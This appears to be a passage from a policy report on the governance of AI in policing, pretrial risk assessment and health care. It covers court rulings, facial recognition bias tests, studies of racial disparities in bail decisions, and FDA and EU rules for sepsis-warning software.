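The Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the cameras was unlawful for three reasons. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy lacked a proper legal basis. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate because the force wrongly assumed that it had such a basis. The force had also breached its legal duty to promote equality by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race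 or sex.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and it considered the intrusion on Bridges proportionate to the benefits. Police could therefore keep using live facial recognition if they wrote clearer rules and checked for bias. The ruling on the equality duty may matter most for other AI tools, because public bodies in Britain cannot simply rely on a vendor's assurance that a product is fair. The duty requires them to investigate possible discrimination, but not to achieve equal error rates.

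Police chiefs adopted a *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* in 2023. It commits forces to using AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, but it is not legally binding. Later professional guidance gives more detail on building and buying AI tools.

The government now plans a law on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would come through the Police Reform Bill and apply in England and Wales. The commissioner who oversees police biometrics supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. Until it does, police forces must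 rely on *Bridges*, general data protection and equality law, and their own policies.

### US states: facial recognition and AI-written reports

Several US states have restricted police use of facial recognition, in different ways:

- Washington's 2020 law generally requires a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, and requires police to tell defendants before trial that they used the technology.
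- Montana's 2023 law generally requires a warrant for a facial recognition search and bans continuous facial surveillance.
- Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to listed crimes, mostly serious ones, and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about them.

Washington and Maryland also forbid police from arresting someone solely on the basis of a facial recognition match. This rule offers limited protection, because the additional evidence may come from a line-up that depends on the same match. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after facial recognition produced his old driving licence photo. They had put the photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had only seen the store's video picked him out. The line-up was not independent evidence, because Williams was included only after the software matched his photo to the similar-looking thief.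 In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to hold a line-up based on a match alone.

Laws on AI-written police reports are newer. Since 2025, Utah has required them to include a disclaimer and a statement that the officer checked them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires officers to disclose the use of AI and sign the report, and requires the agency to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The agency must also record who used the tool and which recordings it drew on. A defence lawyer can then compare both versions with the recordings and see what the officer corrected or failed to correct.

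Many states leave these choices to local agencies. Officers in some New Jersey towns already draft reports with AI, while others are waiting for regulation and proof that it works, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* notes that the White House's March 2026 policy framework calls for federal rules that override state AI laws. But President Trump's December 2025 order, which began that effort, excluded laws on state governments' own use of AI from the proposed override. State rules on police use of AI may therefore survive even if Congress agrees to override other state AI laws.

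### The objection from general-purpose AI

Most of these safeguards assume that someone can test an AI tool and check its output. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this assumption holds only for narrow AI, which is built for one task. They think the usual safeguards fail for general-purpose AI, for example when an officer uses it to summarise a case file.

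Accuracy is harder to check in an AI-generated summary than in a risk score. A court can compare a risk score with what defendants later did. But a summary can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving out an alibi, and there may be no agreed standard for what it should include. Bias is also harder to measure in prose. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and similar behaviour by another as "distressed", and comparing false positive rates would not reveal the difference.

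A language model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer. Relins and Birks worry that officers will trust fluent writing more than a bare number.

Their most important argument is that an agency cannot have thorough human oversight of AI summaries and still save much time. A judge who receives a risk score can add information that the score leaves out, but an officer who receives a summary of 300 pages can find a missing fact only by reading those pages, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

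Relins and Birks also doubt that agencies can identify low-risk uses in advance. A routine summary becomes important if a supervisor relies on it when deciding whether a child is in danger. Many small uses could together change how a whole police force understands its cases, even if each tool seems harmless assessed alone. The Council's low threshold for substantial risk helps with borderline tools, but not with this cumulative effect.

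They recommend that police:

- distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI according to the underlying model, however specialised the product looks;
- prefer a narrow tool where one is viable;
- pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it performs in particular policing tasks.

They also want an independent regulator that could approve uses, require new tests when a model changes and suspend approval. The pause would affect work already under way. Calder and colleagues (2026) found that language-model tools could soon help police in England and Wales summarise intelligence, translate statements and fill in forms, and that some forces were already experimenting with such tasks.

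### The Council's alternative: policies for staff

The Council on Criminal Justice also treats general-purpose AI separately, but defines it differently from Relins and Birks. Its *National Task Force Releases New Framework to Help Criminal Justice Agencies* (2026) gives police report-writing software as an example of purpose-built AI, which should go through the full assessment. Relins and Birks would class the same software as general-purpose if it runs on a large language model, so the pause would cover it.

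The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix J* (2026) recommends that each agency write a policy for chatbots and similar tools that staff start using without a formal purchase. The policy should specify which tasks staff may use AI for and prohibit them from entering sensitive information into external systems unless the agency has reviewed how the provider handles data. A responsible professional should review and disclose any AI-generated content in official work. The agency should also train staff and record who used AI, for what purpose, and who reviewed the result.

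An agency can adopt such a policy quickly, and the restriction on data is useful even if nobody knows how accurate the chatbot is. But the requirement for "substantive" review has the weakness that Relins and Birks describe, because the Council does not explain how a busy officer should check a long summary. The policy also depends on staff admitting that they used AI.

In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026) found no state or federal rules on police staff using unapproved AI. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data mentions AI only once, in a passage on detecting malicious software.

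Relins and Birks argue persuasively that agencies should know how a tool fails before they use it on real cases. The Manchester study also supports their point about oversight, since correcting the drafts used up the time the tool saved. But checking is not always as slow as doing the work. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and an officer who was at the scene can recognise an invented threat without rewriting the whole report.

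They also make testing for some tasks sound harder than it has to be. A department could take 300 recordings from closed cases, have experienced officers agree on the key facts in each, and count the facts the AI omitted or invented. To check for bias, it could have actors read the same words in different accents and compare the drafts. The results would apply only to that task and version of the model, but they would be much better evidence than a general promise of human review. Research on closed cases could also continue during a pause.

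A reasonable compromise would be to pause the uses that are hardest to check, such as long summaries of evidence or intelligence, and allow others once they pass a test like this. The two proposals are close on the most serious decisions, because the Council says a staff policy might, for example, prohibit AI recommendations about individual liberty. Neither a pause nor a policy would stop an officer from using a chatbot on a personal phone, so agencies would also need to offer an approved tool for harmless tasks.

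Few police departments could run these tests themselves. The Council has raised the possibility of shared services and regional review bodies, which could test a product once for many departments. In Britain, the new national centre Police.AI could do the same. But the government created it to speed up investigations, so it may find it hard to tell forces not to use a tool.

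## Effects on racial disparities in criminal justice

A risk score can predict equally well for Black and white defendants and still widen the gap between them, if judges follow it for one group more than for the other. Evidence about accuracy therefore cannot settle whether a tool, or a rule about it, reduces discrimination. There are three separate questions:

- whether the tool is biased, meaning that its errors fall more heavily on one group;
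- whether using the tool changes racial disparities in what happens to people, such as who waits for trial in jail;
- whether the rules around the tool, such as audits and human oversight, change those disparities.

Like the COMPAS dispute, *Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) is about bias in a risk assessment tool. It tests whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score with published weights, predicts differently by race. Such a test shows little about how judges use the score.

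Supporters of pretrial risk scores expect them to narrow racial disparities. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) sets out the argument that scores could correct some of the bias in officials' judgement, since research suggests they are more accurate than that judgement alone. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) also defends the scores, but notes that prominent organisations had changed their position, partly for fear of wider disparities. Several places have adopted scores and kept records that can be used to check whether disparities narrowed.

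### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). In June 2011, a new state law required judges to consider the score and recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Money bail is the sum a defendant must pay to leave jail. In 2018, for example, a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

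The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new arrests also rose. By early 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

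Across the state, white defendants benefited from the law more than Black defendants did, mainly because of where they lived. Judges who saw mostly white defendants became more lenient than other judges did, and Black defendants more often faced judges who had changed little. Once Stevenson allowed for different trends in each circuit court, the law had no effect on racial disparities within a typical court.

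### How judges treated the same recommendation

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky's score at the time came from 12 yes-or-no questions. For instance, a pending case added 7 points and a previous felony conviction added 1. Court staff converted the total into a risk level of low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and gave the judge only the level.

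The law added a recommendation for defendants with risk scores below 14. The score calculation stayed the same, and judges already had access to the risk level. Albright compared how decisions changed between March 2011 and June 2013 for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| No money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
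| Estimated increase from the recommendation | 17.5 percentage points | 9.4 percentage points |

The recommendation helped both groups, but it helped white defendants nearly twice as much. The difference remained when Albright compared defendants with identical scores.

After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, up from 1.4 points before it. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Following it strictly would have slightly widened the original gap, but about 90% of defendants would have avoided money bail, compared with 32% before the law.

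Most of the racial difference arose between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, it shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, but in a handful of others, more than 30% were. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller.

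Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives elected judges political cover, because they can point to the legislature's advice if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges may think this cover is weaker in racially mixed places. The evidence for this motive is indirect, and the link between judges' caseloads and their responses was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

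The study had less than three months of data from before the law. In a 2025 version, Albright estimated that judges had consulted the risk level in only about 80% of cases before doing so became compulsory, so some of the effect may come from judges who started looking at it. That version's abstract and conclusion no longer report the difference between Black and white defendants, so the racial comparison comes from the 2024 draft.

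Despite these weaknesses, Albright's study is unusually relevant to governance because the rule changed while the score did not. The legislature gave the same advice for the same score, and the racial gap grew. To detect this, the state would have had to compare how often each judge departed from the recommendation for defendants in each racial group, because testing the score's accuracy for each group would not have revealed it.

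Kentucky had a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and increased missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no statistically significant effect on new arrests. Judges cannot follow an automatic rule more often for one racial group than another, but racial differences in criminal records can still affect who qualifies.

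### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score in sentencing, partly to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how sentences changed when courts adopted the score. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety.

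One reason was that young people get higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often consider youth a reason for leniency.

The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported racial disparities in the risk score and in its use. Judges were more likely to follow the score's lenient recommendations for white defendants than for Black defendants, much as in Kentucky. According to The Washington Informer, the researchers concluded that the score had "failed to reduce racial disparities".

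The Virginia study shows what happened when judges used a score, but it does not show whether an audit or closer oversight would have helped. It does show that stating a goal was not enough, since judges were explicitly told that the score should reduce the prison population. Judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

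### A randomised trial in Dane County

From 2017 to 2019, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which let them separate the effect of the PSA's risk scores from that of other changes introduced at the same time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return to court.

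In the first analysis, which covered 1,891 cases, giving judges the PSA had little effect on their decisions overall or on existing racial differences. It appeared to widen the gap between men and women by making judges stricter with men it rated as risky.

The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on racial disparities. If a quarter of defendants get cash bail and about half are not white, the standard error of the change in the racial gap would be about 4 percentage points. A trial can reliably detect effects of at least about 2.8 standard errors, so this one could have missed a change smaller than about 11 points.

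A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), examined whether the PSA helped judges avoid two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing people who would not. The PSA's recommendations did not make judges more accurate, and replacing judges with the recommendations would have made decisions worse. They also called for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people.

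If judges had followed risk scores more closely, the racial gap in Kentucky would have been smaller, but non-white defendants in Dane County could have been harmed. A general rule that judges should follow the scores, or should feel free to override them, could reduce disparities in one court and increase them in another.

### New Jersey's bail reform

New Jersey adopted the PSA statewide in January 2017 and almost eliminated money bail. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44%, from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018, according to the state's courts. The courts also compared the jail population on the same October day in 2012 and 2018. About 3,000 fewer Black people were in jail on the later date, but Black people made up 54% of the jail population on both dates.

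The reform probably kept thousands of Black residents out of jail. The gap between the number of Black and white people in jail shrank, but each group's percentage of the jail population barely changed, so whether disparity fell depends on the measure.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of the score, because several other things changed at about the same time:

- judges gained the power to detain dangerous defendants without offering bail;
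- prosecutors had to meet new deadlines for indictments and trials;
- a new pretrial service monitored people after their release;
- police increasingly issued summonses, which let people go home until their court date, in place of arrest warrants.

Any of these changes could have affected the number or racial mix of people in jail. The jail population was also already falling before 2017, and every county adopted the reform on the same day, so there was no unreformed county for comparison. A 2019 evaluation by the research organisation MDRC found that people spent less time in jail, but it assessed the changes together rather than separately.

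The law requires the courts to report on the reform every year. This form of governance may have influenced judges through public scrutiny, but it began at the same time as the other changes, so nobody can tell how much of the fall it caused either.

### Facial recognition tests in Britain

Researchers can test facial recognition for bias more directly than risk scores, because they know whether two photographs show the same person. British police compare images of unknown people, often from security cameras, with about 19 million photographs in the Police National Database, most of them taken after an arrest. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

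The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software behind these searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 police photographs, divided evenly by gender and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 of the test searches, the person was not in the collection, so any match was wrong.

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and police choose the threshold a match has to exceed. This table shows how often those searches produced a wrong match at each threshold. The last column shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the collection.

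| Threshold | Asian people | Black people | White people | Black women | White women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced a wrong match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. The strictest threshold eliminated wrong matches in this test but made the software miss more people. At that threshold, the software found the right person less often for Black people (87%) than for white people (91%).

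A wrong match harms the person in the database whom police may suspect as a result. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who the top wrong matches would be if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, 25% of those wrongly matched would be Black, although Black people made up about 10% of the arrests used in the calculation. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does.

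### What the police did about the threshold

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

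The fall to 14% combines correct and wrong matches, so it does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. The loss could still have been large. The laboratory's photographs were mostly clear, but a blurred image from a security camera may not reach a high threshold even when the match is correct.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that the threshold police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, and at those thresholds the racial gap in wrong matches was large.

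The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the results came out. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given its frequent contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

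The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting. It also bought new software, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The number of people police had questioned because of a wrong match is unknown.

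For a few weeks, a simple safeguard reduced racial bias in the software's errors. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for most governance rules, but it concerns suggested matches, not police stops or arrests. The episode also shows that a safeguard is weak if a tool's users can remove it when it becomes inconvenient. Britain's equality duty requires police to look into possible bias, but the bias remained for more than a year after they found it.

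### Detroit's policy after wrongful arrests

Detroit police wrongly arrested at least three Black people after facial recognition matches: Michael Oliver, Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

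In 2019, the city restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. The 2024 settlement with Williams bars arrests and line-ups based on a match alone. Officers must also be trained on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour. The police agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

These rules address how the known errors happened. All three arrests came before the settlement, but that is weak evidence that the new rules work, because such cases are rare and often become public only when someone sues. At least nine had been documented in the United States by March 2026. Several years without a new case could reflect better policing, luck or slow lawsuits.

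A before-and-after comparison would need a record of every facial recognition search, including the race of the person matched, whether police made an arrest, and whether prosecutors later dropped the charges. Even if the software makes no errors, its use can contribute to racial disparities if police search for people of one race more than others. In the first half of 2020, almost all of the people whose photographs Detroit police searched were Black, according to the department's figures.

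*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 US cities and found larger racial gaps in arrests where police used facial recognition. However, cities that adopt the technology may differ from others in ways that also affect these gaps, and the study did not test whether rules like Detroit's reduce them.

### A study that could test a rule

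None of these studies measures racial disparities before and after an audit, validation or oversight requirement. An earlier systematic review of how using risk scores affects racial disparities found too little evidence for clear conclusions, according to the UMass Chan Medical School, which updated the review.

A good test would take a score that many courts already use, such as the PSA, and introduce one rule without changing the score. For example, judges might have to record a reason for every departure from the recommendation, and a reviewer might send each judge a quarterly comparison of departures by defendants' race. Counties would adopt the rule at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare counties that had adopted it with those still waiting.

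The main outcome could be the gap between the shares of Black and white defendants still in jail a week after arrest. Researchers should report it for all defendants and, separately, for those with the same score and similar charges, because the rule might also change whom the police arrest. They would also need to track missed court dates and new arrests, in case narrowing the racial gap harmed public safety.

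Randomising counties would work better than randomising cases. A judge who has to justify some decisions may start to treat all defendants differently, which would hide part of the rule's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to show how such changes in behaviour can distort a trial's results.

Researchers would also benefit from seeing the same information as the judges. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties where this was possible because judges made their first decision from written files, without a hearing.

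The study would have to be large. Albright's estimate of the racial difference in Kentucky had a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, even though it used about 142,000 cases. With the same precision, a study could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. To detect a change of 4 points, it would need roughly six times as much data, including more judges, since decisions by the same judge tend to be alike. Records covering a longer period before the rule would lower that multiple, but several states would probably still have to take part.

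Jurisdictions would also need to record race consistently. Mapping Pretrial Injustice interviewed officials in places that used pretrial scores. None could link the scores to a reduction in racial disparities, and many did not collect or could not provide figures on the race of people in their jails.

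## Rules for AI in health care

An American court can adopt a pretrial risk score that no regulator has tested. Health care is stricter because many medical manufacturers had to show that their products were safe long before AI. Software that warns hospital staff of sepsis is a good test of how far those older rules apply to AI. It reads a patient's electronic record to detect the condition. A missed case can be fatal, and constant false alarms lead nurses to ignore the warnings.

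### Device classes in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA divides devices into three classes.

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Bandage | No FDA review before sale |
| II | Moderate | Sepsis warning software | 510(k) clearance: the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
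| III | High | Pacemaker | Premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials |

If a device has no existing equivalent, its maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II. Prenosis did this for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis tool that the FDA authorised. For patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, the tool uses up to 22 measurements to assign one of four risk categories.

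In its order of April 2024, FDA (2024) set "special controls" that apply to all later tools of the same type. The maker must:

- test the tool on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, and report results for relevant demographic groups;
- show that staff can use the tool safely and interpret its output;
- describe the test results on the label, including any groups for whom the tool may work less well;
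- monitor the tool in real use and tell users how well it is currently performing.

These controls are more specific than most of the duties in the EU AI Act. They still set no minimum accuracy, although the maker has to justify its performance goals on clinical grounds. They also do not require a tool to perform equally well across patient groups. A maker that finds its tool misses more cases among Black patients has to disclose this, but the controls set no limit on the gap.

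### How a second tool got clearance

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health through the 510(k) route. FDA (2026) found it substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore, although it uses 115 inputs where the ImmunoScore uses 22, updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and covers adults in acute care whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. A 510(k) device can use different technology if it has the same intended use, raises no new kinds of safety question and performs at least as well.

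The change in patients matters a great deal. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis at 2–4% in acute care generally and 20–40% among patients whom doctors already suspect of having it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients:

| | Sepsis already suspected | All acute patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
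| With sepsis | 300 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 20% |

With the same error rates, the alarm would usually be right in one setting and usually wrong in the other. The controls therefore require testing on the patients the maker intends the tool for.

Bayesian cites a 2022 study of 764,707 hospital visits in which doctors confirmed about one alert in three. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alert in time. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so how ill they were or how busy the ward was may explain part of the difference.

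Of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). A hospital can therefore take FDA clearance as evidence that a tool predicts sepsis acceptably well, but seldom as evidence that patients do better when staff use it.

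### Which decision support is exempt

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the test. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
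3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA regards a single measurement as medical information, so a sepsis tool that uses laboratory results and routine blood pressure readings could meet condition 1, but one that reads a continuous heart tracing could not. Both would fail condition 4, because a nurse who has minutes to act cannot check 115 inputs. The medical software firm Sequenex notes that, in the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition.

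The FDA has changed its position on less urgent predictions. In 2022 it advised that software giving a risk score or probability for a condition should be regulated as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency was adding conditions Congress had not written. The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

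The 2026 guidance relaxes the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Both authorised sepsis tools predict sepsis within 24 hours, so the FDA still regulates them.

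The FDA could reverse this policy and start enforcing the rules again without asking Congress, because the software is still legally a device. The agency also issued the guidance without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size.

Medical software can be dangerous even when it isn't used for urgent decisions, though urgency is a reasonable sign of danger. A heart-risk calculator that underestimates risk in one ethnic group could cause thousands of people to miss out on preventive drugs over many years. No single prediction would involve an emergency, and the FDA might never review the software.

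Enforcement has also been inconsistent for tools that address urgent conditions. MedTech Dive reported that about 18 months after the 2022 guidance, hospitals were using sepsis tools that the FDA had never reviewed. The best known came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

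### Updating a cleared model

A sepsis model can get worse after FDA clearance, for instance when a hospital starts using a different blood test. The maker may want to retrain it, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the agency.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the maker will develop and test them. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its sepsis model every year with the same inputs, and to release the new version only if it detects at least as many cases in each demographic group as the current one. If the FDA approved the plan, the maker could release those updates without going back to the agency.

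FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for Bayesian's tool shows that the agency authorised no such plan and that the original review took almost 14 months. If reviewing a major update took that long, hospitals would have to keep using a model that its maker already knew how to improve. With a plan, the maker's tests could miss a new fault that nobody outside the company looks for before release.

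### The anti-discrimination duty

A hospital that buys a cleared sepsis tool has its own legal duties. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and paper flowcharts for sorting patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Insurers' tools for deciding whether care is necessary can also count, as Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains.

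Since May 2025, the organisations covered have also had to make reasonable efforts to find which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of these tools. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) describes the duty to find them as ongoing, so checking once at purchase is not enough.

The regulation is still in force. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that in October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule that concern gender identity. The ruling does not affect the duties on decision support tools.

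The weakness of the duty to search is that it starts from a tool's inputs. Most sepsis models use age, so a hospital should find them. But a model that uses no protected characteristic falls outside the duty, even if the label it was trained to predict is biased. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would probably have had to list it. Even then, someone reviewing how it treated age might never have thought to compare Black and white patients' health. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, although the federal government now gives low priority to cases about unequal effects.

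What counts as "reasonable efforts" also depends on what a hospital can find out, because a small hospital can hardly reduce a bias that the vendor knows about but has not disclosed.

### The label in record software

A separate rule, HTI-1, was meant to give hospitals that information. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to the US health department (HHS, 2023).

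Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with certified health record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. For a sepsis alarm, these include who developed and funded it, which patients it is for, what data was used to train it, how well it performed in tests, and what the developer did to make it fair. The companies also have to manage the tools' risks. If a hospital adds another supplier's tool, the software must provide a place for the same information, but the software company does not have to find it.

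Both duties end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing them as part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and it finalized the removal in October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it keeps the planned cut to the AI label.

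ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule already deal with unsafe or unfair algorithms. It expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside but argues that their real readers were the hospital committees that choose tools and check on them later. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point.

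The essay makes the stronger argument. A hospital can use a label to avoid buying the wrong alarm, even if no nurse opens it during a shift. ONC's reliance on other regulators is also weakly justified, because the FDA does not review exempt decision support, and a hospital needs information from the vendor to meet its anti-discrimination duty. Makers of exempt software still have some reason to explain how it works, since they could lose the exemption if clinicians cannot review its recommendations. Beyond that incentive, hospitals will have to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts.

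### Classification in the European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by how much harm a wrong decision could do. The MDR has no equivalent of the US exemption for reviewable decision support.

| Possible harm from a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible damage to health | III |
| Serious damage to health, or surgery | IIb |
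| Anything less | IIa |

Most other software is in class I. Because untreated sepsis can kill, a literal reading of Rule 11 could put a sepsis alarm in class III. Under guidance from the EU's device regulators, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to a decision. For a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next steps is in IIb, and software that only informs the clinician is in IIa. A maker can therefore aim for a lower class by claiming a smaller role for its alarm, even if nurses treat every alert as an instruction.

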